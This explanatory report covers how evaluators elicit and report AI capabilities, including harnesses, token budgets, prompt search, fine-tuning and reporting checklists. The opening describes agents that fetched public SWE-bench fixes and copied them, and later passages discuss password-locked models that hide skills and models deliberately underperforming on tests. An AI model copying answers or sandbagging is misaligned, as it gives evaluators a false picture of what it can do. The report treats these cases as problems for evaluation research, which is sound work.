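In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the agents had internet access. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real software projects on GitHub, where the developers' fixes are public. The researchers searched the records of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models and found that the agent had fetched the published fix in 312 (71%). In 310 of those, it then edited a file. Claude models did this in only 4 of 445 attempts.

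Of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the internet. The tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the fix helped. The researchers discarded all results from these runs and blocked internet access except for the connection to the model.

They were right to do so, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can find and repair a bug, and a model that copies the repair has shown only that it can search. The tests that decide whether a task counts as solved pass both kinds of solution, since the copied code works. Someone who just wants the bug fixed might be happy with a copied solution, but copying wouldn't work on a new bug, which has no published fix. Counting copied solutions would also favour models that look for answers over models that try to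 solve the problem themselves, which would make comparisons between models misleading.

In these runs the agent got the answer through a tool, even though the prompt may have been fair. An evaluator therefore has to read the record of what the agent did as well as the prompt.

### What benchmark organisers allow

Organisers have to decide whether developers may bring their own harnesses. This has been especially contested at the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The official leaderboard originally gave every model the same system prompt and no custom harness. According to The Decoder, the foundation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system around it. The foundation's example was Claude Opus 4.6, which, with a harness handmade for the purpose,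 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI objected that a shared harness can also hide what a model can do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. With those settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its argument is good because the two settings contain nothing about any particular game. They let the model remember what it has worked out, which a human player does without special help.

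ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts two harnesses: a Standard harness, which carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, and a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the Standard harness, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a provider adapter, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

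Constantin's headline gives the harness too much credit. The harness accounts for the 37-point difference between the two scores, but GPT-6 Astra had already reached 62.7% without it. If the harness raised the score by improving the model's memory, the model still had to work out every game. Running a much weaker model in the same harness would help show how to divide the credit. If the weaker model stayed near zero, the high score would depend on the combination, and neither the model nor the harness should be credited alone.

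François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to the company blog Noqta. The distinction is sensible, but a harness that is general in form can still have been tuned for months on the public games. Testing it on games its builders have never seen is a better check of its generality than reading its description.

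ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts custom systems if they are general-purpose and reproducible, though developers report most of the scores themselves. A separate competition rewards purpose-built systems. The company Tufa Labs won the competition's first round with a small open model that plays each game by writing and running Python code, and later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. Because the prizes go to the whole system, nobody has to decide how much of the success is due to the model.

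Other organisers mostly prefer a shared harness for comparing models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which uses the same harness across nine benchmarks, and the research group Epoch AI, which recommends mini-SWE-agent. A shared harness keeps a developer from winning by spending more on engineering. But it may suit one model better than another, and few customers may ever use it. The paper therefore accepts either a single disclosed harness or a design that varies both models and harnesses.

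Running each model in both a shared harness and its developer's own, as Shi and colleagues did, is a good compromise when the budget allows. The shared harness gives a fairer ranking, and the gap between the two scores shows how much the model depends on software made for it. The higher score matters more for judging danger, provided the model didn't copy the answers.

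## How much elicitation effort to spend

An evaluator can nearly always try another prompt, add a tool or raise the token limit. When to stop depends on whether the score will be used to judge danger, compare models or predict everyday use.

### Matching the effort to the purpose

Evaluating whether a model is dangerous requires the most elicitation effort, partly because determined users will try many prompts. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out in its elicitation guidelines (2024) that outsiders may also improve a model after it is released or stolen. A developer could also have adjusted a model to fail a particular test while keeping the underlying ability, and an evaluator who actively looks for that ability is less likely to be fooled.

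Maximum effort is a poor basis for comparing models because the model that got more attention will tend to win. NAAIMES advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way but allows different prompts, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about it. Equal effort can mean using the same prompt for every model or spending the same number of hours on each model's prompt. Using the same prompt is easier to check, but spending equal hours is fairer to a model that needs unusual wording.

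Equal limits can mislead too if they are tight. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models at most 2.5 million tokens in its cybersecurity tests, to keep the results comparable. AISI acknowledges that this lowers success rates. Its *More compute, more capability* measures each model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, so the low limit had hidden more of what newer models could do. The 14 hours must be an extrapolation, because AISI says the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours.

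McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend comparing models over a wide range of shared budgets. The ranking may differ from one budget to another. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves that a system with a higher ceiling can do worse than its predecessor at the same budget. In Liu's example, the task is to say whether two coins show different faces. The old system sees only one coin, so it is right at most half the time. The new system sees both and could always be right, but on a small budget it can only carry out a rule that always gives the wrong answer. The example is contrived, but a model that needs a lot of reasoning to do well could easily score below a weaker model under a short token limit.

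Ordinary effort is right for predicting everyday use if it matches the effort users will put in. A company that builds a product on a model will usually spend days on the prompt, so testing the model with one bare question would underestimate how well it performs in the product.

Each kind of score misleads when someone uses it for another purpose:

| Score obtained with | Judging danger | Comparing models | Predicting everyday use |
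|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort | Suitable | Favours the model that got more work | Usually too high |
| Equal effort | Too low if the shared limit is tight | Suitable | Wrong if users work under other limits |
| Ordinary effort | Often far too low | Favours models that need little tuning | Suitable |

Researchers often mistake a low-effort score for a limit on what AI can do, at least in academic papers. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. In the typical paper, the models were about 10 points behind the best public model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is about 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on that scale. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor link the problem to the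 elicitation gap, which Apollo Research calls the "evals gap". They didn't rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many of the conclusions a stronger model or more effort would overturn.

### What official guidance asks for

Most official guidance describes how to organise elicitation and leaves the amount to the evaluator. NAAIMES tells evaluators to decide what they want to measure, adjust the prompts and settings by experiment, and record each change with its reason and effect. When the aim is an upper bound, these changes can include rewording a prompt until the model stops refusing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft US guide for voluntary use. NAAIMES notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity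 and reproducibility. A low score caused by a badly formatted prompt would lack internal validity because it would not reflect what the evaluator set out to measure.

Where the concern is misuse, the usual standard is to match the effort an attacker could make. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that attackers differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing power. In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer commits to using fine-tuning, optimised prompts, teams of agents and whatever tools help most, with resources extrapolated to those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave this commitment 75% and rightly asked what resources the developer assumed attackers would have, since an attacker could be a student working for an afternoon or a state working for a year.

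None of this guarantees that a model lacks an ability when a search fails to find it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests at the time couldn't rule out a given harmful capability. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators who rely on evaluations should make developers justify their assumptions, including that the elicitation was good enough, and should halt development if they can't. Taken literally, this would be very strict, since nobody can prove that no better prompt exists. A regulator could instead ask only for evidence that the procedure finds the ability in a model that has it.

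*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls a reference model known to have the skill being tested a positive control. Suppose the evaluator's procedure brings out the skill in 30% of attempts on the reference model. If the new model had the skill to the same degree, ten independent attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time, so ten failures would be good evidence that it doesn't. But if the procedure works on the reference model in only 2% of attempts, ten failures would occur 82% of the time even if the new model had the skill, so they would be very weak evidence. The scoring also has to be strict, because if vague answers count as successes, models without the skill will "succeed" as often as models with it. A positive control is still imperfect, because the new model may respond to different prompts from the reference model.

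### How much extra effort has gained

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving models after training and expressed the improvements as compute-equivalent gains. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* defines this gain as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training compute to get the same improvement. If a search tool raises a score as much as five times the training compute would have, its gain is 5. AISI's protocol cites research that puts the gains from elicitation between 5 and 20. Evaluators can use these figures to compare very different techniques, but not to predict how many points a better prompt will add on a particular test.

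METR (2024) measured GPT-4's success at three levels of elicitation on 195 tasks, such as repairing servers, writing small programs and estimating quantities. With a simple harness, the raw version of the model succeeded on about 5% of them. OpenAI's later training, which taught the model to follow instructions and use tools, raised this to about 30%. METR then added more tools, improved the prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at every step, with a second model trained on human ratings choosing among them. This raised the score to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

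METR tentatively concluded that dramatic improvements are hard to get once a developer has trained a model well for this kind of work. It had tried only some of the known techniques and lacked full access to the model, so others might have done better. Effort could also lower performance, as the same model did noticeably worse with two popular open-source harnesses than with METR's simple one.

In that experiment, scores had stopped rising by the time models reached the limit of 500,000 tokens per task. Such a limit is often too low for newer models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI then tested this more widely by running six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with budgets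 of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also included results from two cybersecurity tests. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The harness was otherwise simple, so a determined team could probably get higher scores.

According to AISI's summary of the work, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on software tasks. On maths and academic questions the gain was about 22%, although the budget for some of these stopped at 5 million. About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks were solved only in attempts that used at least 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

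Longer tasks also need more tokens. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

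Small losses from several settings can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings, such as the tools, the reasoning mode and the prompt, each preserve 90% of a model's performance, 39% is left. If each preserves 95%, 63% is left. They warn that this calculation treats the settings as independent, when in practice a longer reasoning budget may partly make up for a missing tool.

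### Estimating what better prompts would still add

These measurements show what evaluators gained from the techniques they tried. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) try to estimate what untried prompts would add. They break prompts into short parts that reliably raise a model's score, such as "no filler words". They collect these parts from the web, a language model's suggestions and an earlier program for improving prompts, then search for the best combination.

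To estimate how many useful parts they have missed, they borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. If repeated searches keep turning up the same parts, few are left to find. If most parts have turned up only once, there are probably many more. With $f_1$ parts found exactly once and $f_2$ found exactly twice, the estimated number still missing is

$\frac{f_1(f_1 - 1)}{2(f_2 + 1)}$

For example, if 12 parts were found once and 8 were found twice, about 7 are missing. The method tends to underestimate the number of missing parts. Spangher and colleagues then plot the score against the number of parts found and extend the curve to cover the missing ones.

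They tested the predictions on searches they had already run. The predicted score eight parts ahead was typically off by about 2 percentage points. On four of six benchmarks, extending the curve without limit changed the predicted score by 1 point or less, which suggests that the search had found nearly everything it could.

The estimate of the remaining gain covers only prompt parts that the same sources might have supplied, and the fitted curve assumes that the gains level off. The estimate leaves out changes that don't break into short parts, such as the tone of the whole prompt, and an undiscovered part might raise scores far more than the ones already found. For example, someone testing swap counting in 2023 with only reworded questions and pieces of code would have seen scores level off around 27% and might have predicted a ceiling nearby, although a worked trace could reach 100%. An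 evaluator should trust a low estimate only after trying several quite different kinds of prompt.

Spangher and colleagues also tested whether some concepts cannot be put into words. One model labelled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Another model saw the labelled texts and wrote a prompt for the concept, and the researchers checked whether that prompt produced the same labels on new texts. They did this for 1,270 concepts with 14 open models. The models already conveyed 321 of the concepts well, and more capable models did better on another 884. For the remaining 65, many of which depended on a community's identity or in-jokes, performance levelled off at a low level. Giving the models examples barely helped, and even GPT-5.6, which was much stronger than the 14, didn't pass the study's threshold. If a test depends on such a concept, more work on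 the prompt will probably help little with models of this kind.

### When training reveals a skill and when it teaches one

When prompts don't work, the evaluator can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on examples of the task. This may bring out a skill the model already had, or it may teach a new one, in which case the higher score doesn't measure what the original model could do.

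Researchers can test elicitation methods on models with skills they know to be present. They can make such a model by training it to do a task badly unless the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning these models on a few good demonstrations often restored the full skill without the password. In 2025 Hofstätter and colleagues hid skills more thoroughly. Prompting still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning did. METR suggests running an entire elicitation procedure on a password-locked model and checking that the lock doesn't change the final score. This check is demanding, but an artificial lock may be easier to undo than whatever keeps an ordinary model from using a skill.

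Another way to limit the teaching is to train the model on its own answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label solutions to school maths problems as right or wrong. A program searched for a set of labels in which the model could predict each label from the others and no labels contradicted each other, for example by marking two different answers to one problem as right. The model then trained on these labels without ever being told which solutions were correct.

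Training Llama 3 models on their own labels worked as well as training them on the correct labels, both for maths and for a test of common misconceptions. A plain prompt had often done no better than guessing. When the task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written, the model reached 80% after training on its own labels, while people got 60%.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method should fail. The model had to choose the better of two poems, where "better" meant mentioning the sun. Nothing in the model's idea of a good poem suggested this rule, and the model did no better than guessing. The method could draw on concepts the model already had, but it couldn't supply an arbitrary preference. Success with the method is therefore good evidence that the model already had the skill, but failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have the concept and still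 organise its labels around a different one.

Most evaluators will fine-tune with correct answers, and then the amount of data matters. Suppose a model's score on swap counts for lists of eight numbers rises from 30% to 90% after training on 20 solved lists. Twenty lists are far too few for memorising the answers, so the model probably knew most of what it needed. If the same rise takes 20,000 solved lists, the training may well have taught the skill. There is no sharp line between these cases, but two controls help:

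- Train a copy of the model on the same lists with randomly shuffled answers. If its score rises too, the examples mainly taught the answer format.
- Train a much weaker model on the correct examples. If it improves just as much, the examples may contain enough to teach the skill from scratch.

The purpose of the test determines how much it matters whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or drew out one it already had. If attackers can download a model and train it, a harmful skill that takes 1,000 cheap examples to teach is a danger even if the model lacked it before. The evaluator should then report what the training cost. If users can reach the model only through a chat window, the fine-tuned score is less realistic, but it partly allows for better prompts that nobody has found yet. A test for everyday use should include fine-tuning only if the product will include it.

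Evaluators sometimes disagree about what counts as fair elicitation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes this problem for tests of what a model can do without written reasoning. Models that fail these tests may lack the ability, or they may not try hard when they have to answer at once, and there is no standard way to find out which. Light prompting may underestimate a model's ability, while heavy training may teach the model a skill it didn't have. If an evaluator has reason to think a model is deliberately underperforming, a low score from prompting alone is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

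### Lucky prompts and repeated attempts

In the earlier example of choosing a prompt, the best of 20 equally good prompts scored about 59% on 100 lists by luck, although each had a true success rate of 50%. Each score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. On new queries, the selected prompt will score about 50%. Testing 200 prompts would raise the best score to about 64%, while testing 20 prompts on 1,000 queries would lower it to about 53%.

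In practice, some prompts are better than others. Suppose the true success rates of the 20 prompts also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-scoring prompt will then score about 63%, but half of its lead over the average is luck, so it will score about 57% on new queries. The search was still worthwhile because it found a prompt about 7 points better than average, but the 63% is too high and testing on new queries corrects it.

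A model that solves a query 5% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify a correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run all 50 programs and keep one that passes. A patient with 50 different diagnoses can't tell which is right, so their success rate is still about 5%.

A checker that makes mistakes removes much of the benefit of making many attempts. Suppose a model is right in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. It will accept 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted answers are right. Taking the most common answer won't help either if the model gives the same wrong answer in more than 5% of its attempts.

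The 92% figure also assumes that the model has a 5% chance of solving each query on each attempt. A model that always solves one query in twenty and never solves the others would also average 5%, but it would still solve only 5% of the queries after 50 attempts. An evaluator should therefore check the results for each query before predicting how much additional attempts would help.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much a reliable checker adds by letting models submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition, the software reported whether each answer was right and stopped at the first success. In the other, it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark, and the feedback mattered most on SWE-Bench Pro and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Such feedback is fairly realistic for programming,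 since working programmers have tests. Someone with an unanswered expert question has no such check, so a Humanity's Last Exam score obtained with feedback overestimates how well the model would do in normal use.

### From budget to safety margin

Before starting, the evaluator should decide what the test is for and how much effort to spend on it. Effort includes working hours as well as tokens, because a clever prompt can take a person a week to write. To compare models, the evaluator should give each one the same number of hours and the same range of token limits. To measure performance in everyday use, the evaluator should copy the users' set-up and change it only to fix faults in the test itself. An open-ended search makes sense only when estimating an upper bound on what the model can do.

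The evaluator then needs to divide the queries. NAAIMES calls tuning on the same data used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five queries for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. With 200 queries, the last group would have only 40 to 60. A score of 50% on 50 queries has a margin of error of about ±14 points, which is too wide for many decisions. If a program can generate new queries, as with sorting problems, the evaluator may as well hold back several hundred.

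Every attempt at improvement goes into a log, with the change, the score and the reasons for the remaining failures. AISI asks its own researchers to record negative results too, so that colleagues don't repeat them. METR's guidelines sort the failures into groups that call for different treatment:

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do when it appears in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses | Repair it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
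| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair it, or leave it if a fair attempt was made during tuning |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |

Counting a refusal as a success makes sense when judging danger, because an attacker can often remove refusals with a little training. It would be wrong when predicting everyday use, since users will run into the refusals. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it hadn't yet tested in a full evaluation. It also warned that a developer could use reruns to lower a worrying score, and it treated a significant drop after reruns as a sign of gaming.

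The evaluator plots the score against the effort. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a single pass rate doesn't show how the score would change with more effort. When effort is measured in tokens, plotting the curve takes almost no extra work. The evaluator runs each attempt with the largest budget, records how many tokens it had used when it succeeded, and counts how many attempts would have succeeded within each smaller budget. METR did this in its 2024 experiment. The method works only if the model isn't told its budget, because it may work differently when told that few tokens remain.

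Here is an invented curve for hours spent on prompts and tools:

| Hours spent | Score on the tuning queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 8 | 41% |
| 16 | 43% |
| 32 | 44% |

A reasonable rule, written down in advance, would be to stop once two doublings in a row have each added less than 3 points and the log contains no spurious failures. Here, the evaluator would stop at 32 hours. Under METR's rule, which depends only on the failures, evaluators repair all the spurious ones, then continue until they have addressed every major kind of failure, or until they have addressed the five most important kinds and new ones keep appearing.

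Using the curve and the log together is safer, because a flat curve can have other causes. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits and caps on the number of turns can flatten a curve. Trying 30 versions of the same idea can too, so the rule should also require a few attempts with a completely different kind of prompt or tool. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, by contrast, found no sign of a plateau, with each doubling of compute improving performance by about the same amount. When a curve keeps rising like this, the evaluator stops when the money runs out, and the score is only a lower bound.

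After tuning stops, the evaluator runs the final set-up once on the held-out queries. A drop of a few points from the tuning score is normal, but a large drop means the prompts fit the tuning queries too closely. METR also recommends having another team try to improve the result. If that team raises it substantially within a week, the original search stopped too early.

When the aim is to judge whether a model is dangerous, METR's protocol adds a safety margin for improvements made after the test by the developer or by someone who steals the model. AISI notes that falling prices have a similar effect, because budgets that few can afford now will become common. Suppose the model in the table scores 40% on 200 held-out queries, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could reach 55%. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the true score could be 47%. An attacker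 with eight times the evaluator's hours could double the effort three more times. At 2 points per doubling, the larger of the last two gains, that would add 6 points and bring the score to 53%. If earlier models typically gained another 5 points from new tools in the six months before their next test, the total is 58%. This is above 55%, so the developer should add the safeguards.

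## Reporting the result

Jojic and colleagues could truthfully have reported that their 2023 model counted bubble-sort swaps with either 27% or 100% accuracy, depending on the prompt. Either figure alone would mislead readers about the model, and even both together mean little without the prompts.

### What a reader needs to know

| What to report | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
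| Model version, provider and test date | Which model the score belongs to, since products such as ChatGPT keep their name when the model changes |
| Reasoning setting | Whether the model answered at once or after pages of working |
| Full text of the prompt | Whether "with examples" means three solved lists or a complete trace |
| Who wrote the procedure, and how | Whether the method came from the model, a textbook or weeks of work by a researcher |
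| Tools and harness | Whether an ordinary computer did the counting |
| Token limits | Whether the model got the answer wrong or ran out of space |
| Attempts per query, and how the score combines them | Whether 97% means nearly always right, or right at least once in ten tries |
| Number of prompts tried, and the queries used to choose between them | How much of the score is luck |
| Results of reruns | Whether a small difference would appear again |
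| Guessing baseline | Whether 27% is a partial success or close to nothing |

The provider matters because several companies may offer the same open model. NAAIMES warns that their versions can differ materially in capability, for example because one company has compressed the model to save money or accepts only shorter texts. It also notes that a model's answers can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, so an evaluator still needs the reruns at that setting.

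Most of these facts take a few words each. The prompt and the complete records of the runs are longer and can go in an appendix or a public file. The row about who wrote the procedure needs a sentence such as "One of us wrote the trace in about ten hours, using lists that were not in the test."

### What published papers leave out

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how often academic papers give facts like these. They searched a research database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 records. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as a medical or legal one, and gave a numerical result. It could also read the full text of about a quarter of them.

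Across the 12,668 papers with a model listed on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the strongest model in each paper trailed the best public model by a median of 10.45 points. This gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The best models improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in papers improved about two-thirds as fast.

These figures depend on when each test took place, and only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing 180 days before publication. The median gap would have been 14.84 points if they had assumed no delay, and 3.83 points if they had assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points, although authors who report carefully may also choose newer models.

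Vague model names caused a similar problem. In 1,897 of the papers, the main model was identified only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. They could check this assumption against a model named in the full text for 189 papers. It had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. If every unspecified "ChatGPT" meant the best model that ChatGPT offered at the time, the median gap would be only 2.21 points. The median gap stayed above zero under every assumption they tried, so the typical paper probably tested a model that was behind the best. The size of the gap is uncertain, largely because so many papers left out the details needed to calculate it.

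The full texts were no better on most of the settings that affect a score:

| Fact | Share of full texts that give it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All the settings that apply | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

Only 2.2% of abstracts about reasoning models (23 of 1,044) stated whether reasoning was on. Abstracts are short, so the 21.2% for full texts is the more serious failing, but many readers read only the abstract. The 71.9% for prompting strategy is also less reassuring than it looks, because it includes every paper that described its strategy at all. In an earlier audit cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, Ko and colleagues found the exact prompt in 49.1% of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Without the exact wording, a reader can't tell whether the prompt supplied the method.

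An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. This estimate corrects for the extracting model's mistakes, using 231 papers that two people also labelled. With only one person's labels, it would be 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose labels were used. The practice became more common over the period. A general conclusion is easier to defend when a study tested many leading models than when it tested one old model, but the audit counted both the same way.

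### An outdated test can still be right

Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the studies, so a large gap is a reason to check a conclusion before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong. A paper that reports 27% on swap counting for a 2023 model may be correct about that model. The best current model might also fail some of the harder tasks in these papers.

If old models were the main reason for negative findings, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor predicted this pattern but didn't find it. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. The result only compares papers on different tasks, so it doesn't rule out that a stronger model would reverse many individual findings.

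They also measured only whether a paper described its settings. A paper could disclose everything and still have used a bad prompt.

### Developers and leaderboards

The gaps also appear outside academic papers. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results from leaderboards, developers and independent testers. They looked for the minimum settings needed to repeat a test, including the temperature and the limit on output tokens. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, and the token limit was missing for 95.6%.

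For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an independent tester reported a result. The independent reports included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' reports included none. These figures count only the settings a reader can find alongside the score, so they may miss some that developers published in documents that never reached the shared records.

Missing settings matter most when two reports disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their threshold of 5%. Chance, which the threshold ignores, could explain some of the differences. A different token limit or prompt could explain others, but a reader can't check that if neither report gives them. Even the name of the test can be too vague. For example, Reuel and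 colleagues trace a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to one part of a test called MATH-500.

### Checklists

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI, with 13 items:

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| The model | 1. Exact version<br>2. Provider and means of access<br>3. Dates of the test |
| The comparison | 4. Which model of its family, and why<br>5. Whether the claim is about the best AI, AI in ordinary use or one class of model<br>6. What the model is compared with |
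| The settings | 7. Reasoning on or off<br>8. Reasoning effort<br>9. Tools and retrieval<br>10. Harness and use of several turns<br>11. Prompting strategy |
| The results | 12. Sampling settings and runs per question<br>13. Whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

They want journals to reject a paper without review if it fails item 1, 5 or 7, and they estimate that most authors could cover all three in about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification has a different rule, based on items 1 and 3, and they haven't yet reconciled the two.

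Item 11 is the most relevant when the prompt supplies the procedure. Item 10 would reveal software that feeds the model one state at a time, and item 9 would reveal a tool that runs code. Item 13 should stop an author from presenting success with a worked trace as success without help. But neither rejection rule covers the prompt, so a paper could name the exact model, date the test, state that reasoning was off and describe its claim properly, and still pass without mentioning that the prompt contained the algorithm. For tests like swap counting, every paper should be required to include the full prompt.

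The checklist also has no item for who wrote the procedure, how many prompts the evaluator tried, or how well the model did without the procedure. Two papers could both report their prompting strategy as "one worked example" even if one used the first example its author thought of and the other used the best of 50 tried on the test questions themselves.

Another standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), fills part of this gap by setting out what AI developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers. Like VERSIO-AI, it requires the exact model version and the number of runs. It also requires results under alternative conditions, which for swap counting would mean the scores with and without the trace. Developers have to state which results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and what evidence would prove their conclusions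 wrong. These requirements make it harder to decide after the test what the score means.

STREAM's reporting criteria include who wrote the answer key or grading rubric and what qualified them. An evaluator could report the same information about whoever wrote the procedure in the prompt. This matters most in a test of dangerous knowledge.

Publishing such a prompt in full could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. This exception is sensible, but a harmless prompt, such as a bubble-sort trace, can be published in full.

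VERSIO-AI is meant for any published claim about what a model can do, while STREAM's first version covers one kind of test in one field. Neither measures how good the evaluation itself is. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers only how an evaluation is reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test.

NAAIMES's guide is the most useful of the three on the search for a prompt, because it recommends that evaluators record the settings they discarded as well as the ones they kept. However, it does not cover how to interpret results, and a claim such as "the model cannot count swaps" is an error of interpretation.

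### Rewriting a claim

Suppose an evaluator asks a model the bare question with its reasoning off, allows only a number as the answer, and finds that it is usually wrong. The evaluator writes: "The model cannot count bubble-sort swaps." The test covered one wording and one way of answering, but "cannot" covers every prompt, setting and tool. The evaluator should replace the sentence with separate statements, and make only those that a test supports:

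| Narrower statement | What a failure supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The model doesn't reliably count swaps in a direct answer." | Users shouldn't trust its immediate answers to this question | Whether it knows bubble sort, and whether it would succeed by writing out steps |
| "It doesn't reliably count them with written steps of its own." | Its own way of working isn't reliable for lists of this length under these settings | Whether it chose a bad method, made slips or ran out of tokens, and whether a better layout would help |
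| "It doesn't reliably count them when the prompt contains this trace." | It can't be trusted to carry out this procedure on lists of this length | Whether it would manage shorter lists or another layout, and whether it can find the answer by counting out-of-order pairs |
| "It doesn't reliably count them with a code tool." | The model and this tool don't work well enough together | Whether the program was wrong, the tool broke or the model misread the output, and whether it can count swaps in text |

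The evaluator's one test supports only the first statement. Each of the others requires its own test. If the model failed all four tests, that would be much stronger evidence, but the accurate conclusion would still be that this model failed under these four conditions, since a different trace might work and other models might not need one.

Here is how an evaluator who ran all four tests could report them. The model and the numbers are invented:

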